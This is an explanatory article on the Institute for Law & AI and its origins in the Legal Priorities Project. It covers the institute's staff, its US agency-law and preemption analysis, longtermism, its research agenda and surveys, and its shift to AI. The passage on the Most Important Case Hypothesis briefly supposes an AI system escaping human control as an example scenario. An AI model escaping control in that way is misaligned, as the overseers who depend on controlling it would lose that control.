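# The Institute for Law and AI and its origins in the Legal Priorities Project

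## What the institute is, and the legal ideas its work depends on

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is a nonprofit group of lawyers and researchers who study the law of advanced artificial intelligence and advise governments, companies and other organisations on it. Its two hubs are in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. Researchers from Harvard University launched it in August 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, to find out which legal questions matter most for the long-term future and then work on them. The group later narrowed its work to AI and took its present name.

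On its About page, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, LawAI calls itself an independent think tank with no party affiliation. It is independent in that it is not part of any university or government, but it relies on donations and, according to its 2026 job notice *Law & AI Academic Fellowship*, consults for governmental, nonprofit and corporate clients.

LawAI had 28 staff at the end of 2025, up from 20 a year earlier, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, published in May 2026. It expected to grow by another 50% during 2026. The 28 seem to exclude visiting and non-resident fellows, since the report's staff list comes to 28 only without them. Counted the same way, LawAI's *Team* page listed 23 people in June 2026. The page may lag behind hiring, so 28 remains the better figure, but the page doesn't show any of the expected growth.

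Three teams do the research. The US Law and Policy team drafts model legislation, briefs legislative staff and comments on bills. It works on the powers and procedures of regulators, the regulation of AI through computing power ("compute"), and liability and insurance. Compute interests the team because, unlike data or algorithms, it can be detected, measured and cut off by outsiders.

The EU Law team focuses on the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and on how the EU will enforce those rules. In 2026 the team and the University of Cambridge began publishing a legal commentary on them. LawAI's *Research* page also lists a workstream on a German AI safety and security institute.

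Legal Frontiers, the third team, works on problems that legislators have mostly not addressed yet. Its best-known proposal is law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse actions that would break a defined set of laws. It also produced Chips for Peace, a framework for international AI governance, and has started work on how governments and companies could automate tasks such as checking compliance.

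### People and dates

Christoph Winter has led the group from the start. At the launch he had posts at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City. He is now LawAI's director and an assistant professor of law and AI at Cambridge. The Legal Priorities Project named three other founding members in 2020. Eric Martínez, then at MIT, went on to teach at the University of Chicago's law school and was also a research fellow at LawAI by June 2026. Cullen O'Keefe, then at OpenAI, is now LawAI's director of research. Jonas Freund, who published earlier work as Jonas Schuett, was then at Goethe University Frankfurt and now works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group on AI policy.

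Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock joined later and matter as much for the American work. Arnold, a Harvard-trained lawyer and former clerk at a federal appeals court, directs US policy. Bullock, a senior research fellow on the same team, writes about how to define advanced models and about the conflict between federal and state AI law.

The 2025 annual report lists four board members: Winter, Martínez, Freund and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Three of them founded the group, and one of those three runs it. This is fairly common in young nonprofits, but it leaves only one director who is not a founder.

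LawAI now traces its roots to Harvard Law School in 2019. Schuett, writing at the time of the launch in *Introducing the Legal Priorities Project* (2020), said the idea began in the law school's effective altruism group in the fall of 2018. The table's dates for the two federal decisions come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the other dates come from the group's own publications and the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry.

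| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Fall 2018 | Idea for the project at Harvard Law School |
| 30 August 2020 | Public launch of the Legal Priorities Project |
| 6 January 2021 | Research agenda |
| 2 May 2023 | Annual report for 2022, still under the old name |
| After May 2023 | New name: Institute for Law & AI |
| September 2024 | "Legal Considerations for Defining 'Frontier Model'" |
| February 2025 | "The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance" |
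| May 2025 | "Law-Following AI" |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate vote, 99 to 1, against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| August 2025 | First Workshop on Law-Following AI |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 on state AI laws |
| Early 2026 | First Winter Research Fellowship |
| April 2026 | "Radical Optionality"; announcement of the Cambridge Commentary |
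| May 2026 | Annual report for 2025 |

### How a US agency gets its power, and how courts check it

Much of LawAI's US work starts from the fact that a federal regulator has only the powers Congress has given it by statute, which lawyers call its statutory authority. An agency can use this authority to write rules that bind companies much as a law does, but a rule that goes beyond it is void, even if it is sensible.

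Suppose, for example, that in 1975 Congress set up a Household Products Board and gave it power to "set reasonable safety standards for household products". In 2027 the Board issues a rule that no company may offer an AI assistant to American households until it has run a list of safety tests and the Board has approved the results.

An AI company sues, arguing that a web-based assistant is not a household product and that the power to set standards does not include the power to approve each release. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, federal courts must set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's statutory authority, so the judge has to decide what a phrase from 1975 covers.

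Until 2024 the Board would have had an advantage, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Stretching "household products" to cover software that people use at home is not absurd, and under *Chevron* courts might have accepted it.

The Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which herring-fishing companies challenged a federal rule making them pay for government observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best. They may find an agency's expertise persuasive, but they cannot defer to its reading just because the statute is ambiguous. The Board's reading of "household products" would have to be the best one, not just a possible one.

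Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion, and the word "reasonable" in the Board's statute probably does that. The judge would decide what "household products" means but leave the Board some latitude over how strict a reasonable standard for toasters should be. The ruling therefore limits agencies most when they apply an old statute to a technology its drafters never considered, and it gives people drafting new statutes a strong reason to specify what they want the agency to decide.

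If the judge thinks the Board's reading is the better one, the company can still invoke the major questions doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that in extraordinary cases, where an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance, the agency needs clear authorisation from Congress and not just a plausible reading of the statute. The Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a seldom-used provision of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal, and it lost.

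The Board is vulnerable in the same way, because it claims that a few words about household goods let it decide what one of the country's largest industries may release. A narrower rule, such as a standard for ovens that take voice commands, would probably not trigger the doctrine at all. The Court has identified signs of a major question (the cost of the rule, the political controversy around it, the novelty of the claimed power) but has set no threshold, so nobody can say exactly where the line falls.

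Defenders of the doctrine argue that it leaves the biggest policy decisions to elected legislators. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, answered that Congress often uses broad words deliberately, so that agencies can deal with problems it cannot foresee. The disagreement matters for AI because Congress passed most of the statutes that regulators might use long before anyone was selling AI systems.

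If the Board wins on both points, its rule is valid federal law, which overrides conflicting state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. This is called preemption. For example, a state might have two laws on AI assistants. One requires companies to report serious injuries to the state within three days. The other requires them to publish safety test results that the Board's rule makes confidential. The reporting law still applies, because a company can obey both it and the Board's rule. The publication law is preempted, because a company cannot both publish the results and keep them confidential.

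This is conflict preemption, which also covers state laws that obstruct a federal law's purpose. That test is much vaguer and produces much of the litigation. Courts sometimes also infer that Congress meant to occupy a whole field and leave no room for state law. Congress can avoid this uncertainty by including an express preemption clause. A clause that sets a ceiling bars states from adding requirements, while one that sets a floor allows stricter state laws and overrides weaker ones. A savings clause lists the kinds of state law that survive in either case.

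One House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, has involved nearly all of these devices. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, but its savings clauses would preserve generally applicable law and protections for minors, among other things. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary that replaces the bar with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

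An agency's rule can preempt state law only if the rule itself is valid. If the court strikes down the Board's rule, the state laws have no federal rule to conflict with, and both stand. The same issue arises in real disputes. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, asked for comment on a proposed policy statement under which a federal scheme would displace a state law like Colorado's AI Act if the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Its director, Alan Butler, makes a similar objection to the executive order of December 2025, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The task force can bring suits, but the president cannot cancel a state's statute by order alone.

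### Effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk

The group's founders drew on a second set of ideas, and these come from moral philosophy.

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford. Its members usually compare causes by how large the problem is, how few people already work on it, and how far extra effort would help. The founders of the Legal Priorities Project applied the same test to law. When nuclear security came up in the discussion below the launch post, the project replied that the subject might go on the agenda but was perhaps less neglected than the others.

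Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a key moral priority now. Its proponents argue, roughly, that future people count as much as people alive today, that there may be very many of them, and that what we do now can affect whether they live and how well. *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the philosopher William MacAskill, brought the view to a wide readership. Critics most often dispute the last claim, because we are bad at predicting the effects of our actions over decades, let alone millennia. Some also deny that we owe anything to people who may never exist. Schuett wrote in the launch post that longtermism had shaped the project's first choice of subjects.

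An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2002 paper. Permanent loss of potential includes outcomes that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would not count if civilisation recovered. Longtermists give existential risks special weight because the loss would include every later generation. Contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still describe LawAI's purpose as reducing existential risk. LawAI writes of "security, welfare, and the rule of law" on its own About page and uses none of the movement's terms. That may reflect a change of mind or only a change of audience.

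Open Philanthropy is a large American grantmaker that has funded much of the research on risks from AI. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Most of Open Philanthropy's money has come from Moskovitz's fortune. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so earlier grants usually appear under the old name.

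## Legal priorities research: the founding argument

The project's origins at Harvard Law School are dated to both the fall of 2018 and 2019, probably because the dates mark different events. The idea came up in the school's effective altruism group in the fall of 2018. LawAI connects 2019 with Winter and Martínez, who met at the school and launched the project with help from O'Keefe and Freund. In its review of 2022, the Legal Priorities Project dated its inception to late 2019, so the idea seems to have come about a year before the organisation.

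By the public launch in August 2020, the founders had raised money from an early donor, registered a nonprofit, hosted a seminar at the law school and run a summer fellowship. They hoped to publish a research agenda that December, but it came out in January 2021 as *Legal priorities research*, by Winter and nine co-authors.

### Choosing problems and working on them

Legal priorities researchers work out which problems legal scholars should study, which is meta-level research, and then study those problems, which is object-level research. The Legal Priorities Project used both terms in an early description of itself, which the legal research blog beSpacific reprinted. A scholar deciding whether to spend three years on the law of laboratory accidents or the law of mining in space is working at the meta-level. If she picks laboratory accidents and works out who should pay when a pathogen escapes,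 she is doing object-level research.

Winter explained the idea further in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (2021). He said the aim is to solve the biggest problems in the world by legal means, rather than the biggest problems within law. A pandemic, for example, can rank above long court delays because safety rules for laboratories might prevent one, even though a pandemic isn't a legal problem. Winter described the field as a branch of global priorities research, in which philosophers and economists ask which of the world's problems deserve the most effort.

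The agenda has four focus areas and names two more as candidates for later work. The table paraphrases one of the agenda's questions for each.

| Area | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | How should legislators define the scope of AI safety rules? |
| Synthetic biology | What could laboratories learn from the way airlines report accidents? |
| Institutional design | How might institutions weigh the very different interests of different kinds of sentient beings? |
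| Meta-research | How can one tell whether a risk calls for national or international law? |
| Space governance (candidate) | Who should own resources found in space, and how should countries share the benefits? |
| Animal law (candidate) | Which legal mechanisms do animals the most good, and why? |

The group named extreme climate change as one of its four areas in the launch post, but replaced it with meta-research in the agenda. The group later returned to climate in a supplementary chapter by Daniel Bertram, listed as forthcoming in its review of 2022.

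The agenda's case for including animal law alongside extinction risks is that few animal lawyers think about the far future and few longtermists think about other species. A reader quoted this argument below the Legal Priorities Project's announcement. If future generations matter because they can suffer or flourish, the same reasoning seems to apply to animals. The authors were unsure whether gradual or fundamental legal change would help animals more, and expected the best approach to combine the two.

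### The argument and its weak points

The agenda claims that cause prioritisation, which means deciding deliberately which problems to work on, is both important and neglected in legal research. Spelled out, the case for it rests on four premises:

1. Legal scholars can choose the questions they work on.
2. Some of those questions matter far more than others.
3. Scholars neglect many of the questions that matter most.
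4. The welfare of future generations counts heavily in deciding what matters.

If all four hold, scholars should compare questions before choosing one, and many should change subject. The argument also assumes that legal research can affect the world, because otherwise the choice of question would matter little.

Tenured law professors have more freedom than most academics to choose what they study, because they need no laboratory and little money. Junior scholars have less freedom because they need publications that hiring committees will value. British universities also answer to the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment that affects their funding. *Legal research and the public good* (Conaghan, 2023) draws on long experience of that assessment to consider the growing weight it places on research that serves the public. This emphasis could help the Legal Priorities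 Project's case, but assessors look for effects they can document, and there is little to document when a disaster doesn't happen.

The group also had trouble hiring. It advertised three positions in early 2022 and filled one. It reported that many applicants were highly qualified, but most were very new to its priorities. So legal scholars can change subject, but it can take them years to become useful in a new one.

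Suppose a paper on laboratory safety law has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, and a paper on tenancy law has a one-in-ten chance of sparing 1,000 families an unlawful eviction. With about 8 billion people alive, the laboratory paper would save 8,000 lives on average, while the tenancy paper would spare 100 families. The laboratory paper looks far more important, even to someone who cares only about people alive today.

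The weak point of the argument is the one-in-a-million probability, which nobody has measured. If the true chance is one in a trillion, the laboratory paper saves 0.008 lives on average, and the tenancy paper is the better choice. A longtermist can answer that 100 trillion people may live in the future, in which case even the smaller chance would save 100 lives on average. The weight given to future generations therefore matters most when the probabilities are smallest and hardest to check. Some critics of existential risk research object that this kind of reasoning takes too little from established methods of risk assessment and depends on moral views that most people don't share.

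Winter made a more modest claim on the podcast. He said that setting priorities does not require longtermism, and that scholars with other values can rank questions differently as long as they state their assumptions. This version is hard to disagree with, but it gives much less guidance, since a scholar who cares mainly about housing could follow it and go on writing about tenancy law.

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, has considered expanding into law. *Legal scholarship* (David Reinstein and Dylan R., 2024) treated the impact of legal research as an open question that would help decide whether the expansion was worthwhile. The Unjournal's *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that judges' use of scholarship is substantial and rising, and presents a prototype that uses AI to rank legal papers. Even if judges cite more scholarship,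 they may cite it to support conclusions they had already reached. The prototype is a separate attempt at roughly the task the Legal Priorities Project set itself, but it ranks existing papers, while the project's agenda was mostly about papers not yet written.

In January 2021, the agenda had a good case that legal scholars were neglecting AI safety. That case was weaker by March 2024, because eight legal scholars had published their own list of questions on the subject, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues, 2024). The two efforts were not entirely separate, since one of the eight, Noam Kolt, had joined the Legal Priorities Project as an affiliate in 2022.

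The claim of neglect was weaker for future generations in general. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler, writing for the project, found that 81 of 196 national constitutions (41%) referred to future generations in 2021, a trend that began in the early 1990s. They complained that scholars had overlooked this trend, which is a narrower kind of neglect. In 2021 Germany's constitutional court held that the state could not push most of the burden of cutting emissions onto later generations. Alemanno (2024), in *Protecting Future People's Future*, describes growing public acceptance of duties to the future and sees the remaining problem as putting them into practice.

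Climate law is a hard case for the method because it is important but crowded. Condon, Winter and Schuett still analysed it as a priority area and looked for specific areas of research within it. This is sensible, because a busy field can still contain questions that nobody is working on. But it also makes neglect much harder to judge from outside, since one has to know the field well to see the gaps.

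Winter himself raised a further difficulty on the podcast, that people often call for new regulation without checking what existing law already covers. He gave the example of criminal endangerment. An arsonist gets a heavier sentence for endangering someone inside a house, even if that person survives, and may also be punished for taking the risk that someone was inside, even if the house was empty. Winter suggested that developing transformative AI without making sure it will not go badly wrong might already meet this standard.

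That suggestion seems optimistic. Setting fire to a house is already a crime, and the danger makes it a more serious one, whereas training an AI model is normally legal. A prosecutor would need an offence that covers it, and courts generally refuse to apply criminal statutes to conduct they do not describe. The suggestion still shows why scholars should check existing law before they call a question neglected.

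### Future generations in court

The claim that future generations count heavily is the most contested part of the argument. Besides its philosophical difficulties, it raises a legal one, because someone has to represent people who do not exist yet, and that representative will have power over people alive now.

In 2021 Winter leaned towards the courts, though he said he was not sure. Future people have no vote and no lobby, and courts in liberal democracies protect groups that lose out in elections. He also thought that most other longtermists were already concentrating on legislatures. He acknowledged that written protections alone do not achieve much. Nigeria and South Sudan put funds for future generations in their constitutions but never set them up, and he put the average lifespan of a constitution at only 16 years.

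In August 2022 the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog published "Longtermism and the Law", a symposium on these problems. It came out of a conference that the Legal Priorities Project and the University of Hamburg had held in June. The organisers had encouraged contributors to consult the project's agenda (The Faculty Lounge, *Call for Proposals*, 2021). Most of the writers were therefore sympathetic, and their objections mainly concern how, rather than whether, law should protect the future.

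In a 2022 Verfassungsblog article, *In Dubio Pro Futura*, Christoph Bublitz and Winter argued that when the law allows several acceptable answers, a court should choose the one most favourable to the future of humanity. The Latin title, "when in doubt, for the future", echoes the criminal law rule that doubt favours the accused.

The rule is hard to apply. For example, a statute might let a laboratory work with dangerous viruses if it has "adequate safeguards", and a court might find a strict and a lenient reading equally acceptable. The strict reading would close the laboratory and remove the risk of a virus escaping. But the laboratory may be developing a vaccine against the next pandemic, in which case the lenient reading could be better for humanity. The court has to forecast which danger is greater, and judges have no special skill at that. The rule for criminal trials avoids this problem,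 because a judge always knows which result favours the accused.

American courts would also have fewer chances to use the rule. Since *Loper Bright*, judges reviewing an agency's reading of a statute have to look for the best reading, so they could use the rule only if they found two readings equally good.

In *Extratemporal Jurisdiction* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Daniel Bertram argued that a court has legitimate authority over future events when its ruling preserves choices for later generations. On this test, a judge could stop a company from destroying a species' last habitat, because extinction is irreversible, but would have weaker grounds for deciding how a future society should divide its wealth. The test helps less in the laboratory case, because an escaped virus and a missing vaccine could each leave later generations with fewer choices.

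Oren Perez wrote about problems that take several generations to solve. Each government has to carry on the work of the last, so today's government has reason to bind its successors. This conflicts with what Perez calls citizen sovereignty, the democratic ideal that each generation makes its own choices. The conflict is especially awkward for longtermists, because citizens in 2100 are among the future generations they want to protect, and those citizens may want to repeal the protection.

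Gareth Davies looked for a different foundation by asking what the future can do for us. He argued that solidarity between generations is more persuasive when it is reciprocal. Reciprocity may move voters more than a calculation about trillions of possible people, but it probably gives less weight to people in the distant future, since our ties to them are much weaker.

### The survey of law professors

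Martínez and Winter surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities across the English-speaking world to find out whether lawyers already accept the values behind the project. Martínez and Winter explained in the symposium that respondents rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the law protects various groups now and how much it should. The groups included present people, animals, the environment, AI, and future people, whom the survey divided into those living within 25 years, 25 to 100 years from now, and later.

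The professors wanted people living more than 100 years from now to have more than three times the protection they thought the law currently gives them. This gap was wider than for any other group in the survey, including animals, the environment and people in other countries. The professors wanted these future people to have about as much protection as they thought people alive today already have. The results held across age, gender, politics and legal training.

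This is good evidence that law professors do not dismiss the far future, but it does not show that they are longtermists. They still wanted less protection for more distant people, though this decline was much less steep than the decline in the protection they thought existed. They could also rate every group highly, because a scale from 0 to 100 did not require them to take protection away from one group to give it to another, as a legislature with a budget has to do. The survey would have tested the argument better if it had asked professors whether they would give up their own research topics.

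The survey also covered the assumption that law can make a difference, and 72% of the professors said that legal mechanisms are among the most predictable and feasible ways to influence the long-term future. Winter said on the podcast that climate change scored especially high. He thought this made some sense, because we know much more about mitigating climate change than about solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

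These answers are weaker evidence than the ones about values. For example, the professors rated environmental law as a better way to influence the long-term future than law as a whole, which makes no sense because anything environmental law can achieve is also something law can achieve. Winter called this one of the funniest results and suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific case more likely than the general category that contains it. People make this mistake when the specific case is easier to picture. In a post on the survey, the Environmental Law Institute noted that people commonly associate both environmental law and climate change with future generations.

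Law professors are experts on the content of the law, but few have a record of predicting its effects over a century. The authors accepted this and suggested that later studies survey forecasters instead.

Martínez and Winter also surveyed more than 1,000 American adults without legal expertise, and reported that they too wanted more protection for the far future than the law now provides. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023) disputes the common assumption that ordinary people find longtermist principles strange. Their results weaken the objection that only a small philosophical movement cares about the far future, but are less relevant to the stronger claim that the far future's interests should usually outweigh present ones.

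### What "existential risk" would mean in a statute

The same two authors also studied the ordinary meaning of "existential risk" and how people's understanding of the term could help lawmakers who want to regulate such risks. The paper was under review at the end of 2022.

Courts usually give an undefined word in a statute its ordinary meaning. They do this after a dispute has started, when the wording is fixed and each side has a reason to prefer one reading. In ex ante ordinary meaning analysis, researchers ask ordinary people what a term covers before the legislature votes, so the drafters can keep the word, replace it or define it.

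Suppose a law includes the clause "The Secretary shall publish, every five years, a plan to reduce existential risk from new technologies," and the Secretary publishes a plan that covers only human extinction. A campaign group sues because the plan ignores the possibility that new surveillance tools could keep a worldwide dictatorship in power permanently.

The experts' definition supports the campaigners, since it covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post on the EA Forum, cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who even includes cases where the loss is only nearly complete and deliberately leaves the threshold vague. But a court looking for the ordinary meaning may find that most people take "existential" to mean extinction, or use it for anything that threatens the survival of a company or a country. The campaigners would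 lose under the first meaning, and the second might require the Secretary to write plans for threats to individual companies, such as struggling car makers.

If a survey before the vote found that most respondents thought the term meant only extinction, drafters who wanted it to cover permanent dictatorship would know to add a definition. If the answers were split, the drafters would know that leaving the term undefined risks a lawsuit.

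The survey questions would need careful wording, because judges sometimes use "ordinary meaning" for any sense a word can bear and sometimes for the most frequent one. More people would probably agree that a permanent dictatorship could count as an existential risk than would name it when asked for an example.

Drafters also cannot solve the problem just by copying the experts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. One open issue is whether a catastrophe is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, the probability-weighted average value of the possible futures. An event that leaves a wonderful future possible but makes it extremely unlikely destroys most of the expected value, though on some readings it does not destroy the potential.

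Congress used a narrower and simpler definition of existential risk in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The definition covers only human extinction, not permanent dictatorship. The act uses a separate, broader term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would seriously set back civilisation.

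## Why the group narrowed to AI

AI was one of four focus areas in the Legal Priorities Project's 2021 agenda. By early 2024 it was the only one, and the group had renamed itself the Institute for Law and AI. The group explained the change most fully in its review of 2022, published in May 2023. At that point it still described its purpose as reducing existential risk and helping future generations flourish, and it was still working on pandemics. But it expected AI to become more central during 2023, and it listed five developments that had made it rethink its strategy.

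### Five reasons and what each one changed

The most consequential reason was a change in forecasts. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The group wrote that expected "timelines", the term people who work on AI risk use for their estimates of when it will arrive, had become much shorter. It admitted in a footnote that it had not anticipated this two and a half years earlier. It did not give a date.

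The group reasoned that if transformative AI arrives soon, an American company is more likely to build it. So after several years of work on international law, constitutions and general legal theory, it moved towards US law. It wanted to study computing power, the First Amendment, the major questions doctrine and Section 230, the statute that protects websites from liability for most of what their users post. It kept some international work, including a paper arguing that states already have a legal duty to mitigate existential risk.

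Shorter timelines also affected what the group published. In 2022 it had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers, and journals and book editors accepted seven of its peer-reviewed papers. For 2023 it planned more reports, primers and blog posts, because it could finish them sooner and write them for particular decision-makers. It promised to keep vetting its work internally and asking experts for comments.

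The first results came in November 2023, when Matthijs Maas, a senior research fellow, shared *Three new reports reviewing research and concepts in advanced AI governance*, which totaled 283 pages with appendices. He directed busy readers to the summary on pages 3 to 5 of each.

The group's next reason was the attention that AI had received since the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat and GPT-4. The group thought policymakers might take the risk of misaligned AI seriously, which would create openings for good regulation, or they might recognise how powerful AI was but ignore alignment and lock in harmful policies. It concluded that specific legal advice had become more valuable in either case.

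This is plausible, but the same attention makes AI less neglected, which counts against choosing it by the founders' own test. The group did not discuss this. It could have answered that most of the newcomers would work on copyright, privacy and discrimination rather than catastrophic risks.

The group had little direct experience of policy, so it was cautious about how it would use the new attention. It planned to supply research to people already working on a policy rather than start its own campaigns. In keeping with this plan, Mackenzie Arnold spoke on 8 November 2023 at a Senate forum on AI, privacy and liability convened by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. Arnold (2023) argued in *Statement to the U.S. Senate* that existing liability law will work well in some respects, but that AI could also lead courts to penalise the wrong people and leave victims without compensation.

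The third reason was growing agreement among researchers about which measures would reduce AI risk. The group's examples were safety evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and the regulation of compute. Lawyers can do more with specific measures than with a general worry about AI, because they can work out, for example, who has the authority to require a test. In one new project, the group set out to examine whether existing legal principles already oblige developers of large language models to run safety evaluations. A leading candidate was the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act against a serious danger before the science is settled. The group also planned to examine the drawbacks of imposing such duties widely.

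The group's fourth reason was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and his Future Fund had supported many longtermist projects, including the Legal Priorities Project. The group wrote that legal academics and policymakers had since become less receptive to openly longtermist work. It offered no data, but it was in regular contact with both and would probably have noticed a change.

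The wariness undermined a central part of the group's plan, which was to establish longtermism as a respectable subject in law schools. Surveys of law professors and a proposed encyclopedia entry on legal longtermism had served that plan. The group called this work "field-building inspired research" and decided to do less of it, but kept its fellowships and other events. It also attributed the change to the old plan's long timeline, since building an academic field takes decades.

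Finally, the group expected diminishing returns from further work on future generations in general. It believed it had already done much to show that legal protection for them is common sense, and it had contributed research to efforts such as the Maastricht Principles, a statement on the human rights of future generations. It decided to start no major new projects on the subject, though it might still take up good opportunities.

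Whether returns were diminishing depends on what the group wanted. It had mostly answered whether people sympathise with future generations, so another survey would have added little, but it had barely started to secure protection for them. The claim of success is also in tension with the worry about FTX, because an audience that was turning away from longtermism might have needed more persuading.

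### The Most Important Case Hypothesis

The review also proposed a way to choose between laws. Governments often use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a law's estimated benefits and costs in money. In 2022 the group had run a writing competition, with prizes of up to $30,000, on how such analysis could account for catastrophic risks. The Most Important Case Hypothesis grew out of the same interest. The group tentatively defined it as the idea that most of a law's effect on society may depend on how well it handles a few extremely important cases, not on how well it works on average. A "case" here is a scenario, such as an AI system escaping human control, and need not involve a court.

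Suppose a legislature can pass only one of two laws. Law A makes companies check their hiring and lending software for errors. Law B makes developers test the most powerful AI models before release. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Law A | Law B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday benefits | $40 billion | $5 billion |
| Costs | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Everyday benefits minus costs | $30 billion | −$15 billion |
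| Reduction in the chance of human extinction | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Value of that reduction | $0 | $8 trillion |
| Total | $30 billion | About $7,985 billion |

The $8 trillion is one ten-thousandth of $80,000 trillion, the total value of 8 billion lives at $10 million each. Law A is better in everyday life, but Law B is more than 250 times better overall. An analyst who accepted the hypothesis could save a lot of work by ignoring the first three rows and still rank the laws correctly.

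The example counts only people alive today. The group had in mind a longtermist version of the analysis, which would also count later generations and not use traditional discount rates. A discount rate reduces the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage each year. At 7%, a rate that US agencies have long used, $8 trillion of benefit is worth about $4 trillion today if it comes in 10 years, but only about $9 billion if it comes in 100. Law B is clearly better in the first case and worse in the second. Shorter timelines therefore also make the choice of discount rate less important. The group also noted that Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman recommend using traditional cost-benefit analysis when making the argument to governments.

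The hypothesis can go badly wrong when nobody knows whether a law would help or hurt in the important case. Law B, for example, might drive development to countries with careless companies. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. Its expected benefit falls to $1.6 trillion, and it still ranks higher. If the forecaster reverses the percentages, Law B does $1.6 trillion of expected harm. The ranking then depends on a judgement that reasonable forecasters could make either way, while figures people can estimate fairly well, such as the cost of testing software, have almost no influence.

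The hypothesis also favours laws written for disasters people have already imagined. Law A might create a team of software inspectors who turn out to be essential in an emergency nobody predicted, but the table leaves out that benefit.

The group knew that the hypothesis was untested and warned that it might fail entirely. It wanted forecasters to estimate how laws would affect particular scenarios, and it was planning experiments in which real judges would decide the same cases about catastrophic risk under different laws, to find out which laws made a difference. Most of its research time would still go to ordinary legal analysis of proposals that already looked promising. The review contains no ranking of laws or subjects based on the hypothesis, so the hypothesis probably did not decide the move to AI. But it helps explain why the group was willing to specialise, since anyone who believes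 that one scenario outweighs the rest has little reason to spread their work across many.

### When the name changed

The Legal Priorities Project narrowed its focus to AI before it changed its name. For its *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*, which had a July deadline, the group invited applicants to study how law could reduce existential risks from AI. Arnold's Senate statement in November 2023 and Maas's post on 28 November were both still under the old name.

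The earliest dated use of the new name seems to be a call for summer fellows from 7 February 2024, in which the group introduced itself as LawAI, "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The change therefore became public between those two dates. The EA Forum's list of posts about the group doesn't include an announcement of the change.

Older publications can mislead on this point because the institute has put its new name on some of them. The current copy of *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review by Maas (2023), is dated November 2023 and names the Institute for Law & AI as publisher, but his forum post that month attributed the series it belongs to to LPP. The institute's website also now presents a June 2023 comment on federal cost-benefit rules as LawAI's thoughts.

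The wording of the fellowship calls also changed, from "existential risks" from AI in 2023 to risks from "transformative" AI in 2024. The group posted both calls on the EA Forum, so a change of audience can't explain the difference. Two advertisements are not much evidence, but they suggest that the group was changing how it described its work, even to readers comfortable with the older term. The nine sample topics in the 2024 call included liability, the existing powers of US agencies, the First Amendment and EU law, but none concerned pandemics or future generations in general.

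### Method, reputation or money

LawAI now gives a shorter account on its About page, where it says that it explored subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and saw a clear gap in rigorous legal research on it. Like the 2022 review, this account puts AI first, but it leaves out shorter timelines, FTX and the retreat from work on future generations. It also adds the research gap as a reason, whereas the review had stressed how much attention AI was getting.

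The origin story on the institute's website leaves out most of what connects it to longtermism, though such accounts have to be short. In LawAI's annual report for 2025, Winter wrote that decisions in the coming years could shape humanity's path for decades, a much shorter period than longtermists usually have in mind.

The group may have narrowed to AI by applying its own method, which was to rank problems and change course when the evidence changed. It gave its reasons in 2023, while the change was still happening. Some of the move also came before the FTX collapse. The only senior researcher the group hired after advertising in early 2022 was Maas, who specialised in AI and was posting on the forum about AI governance by July.

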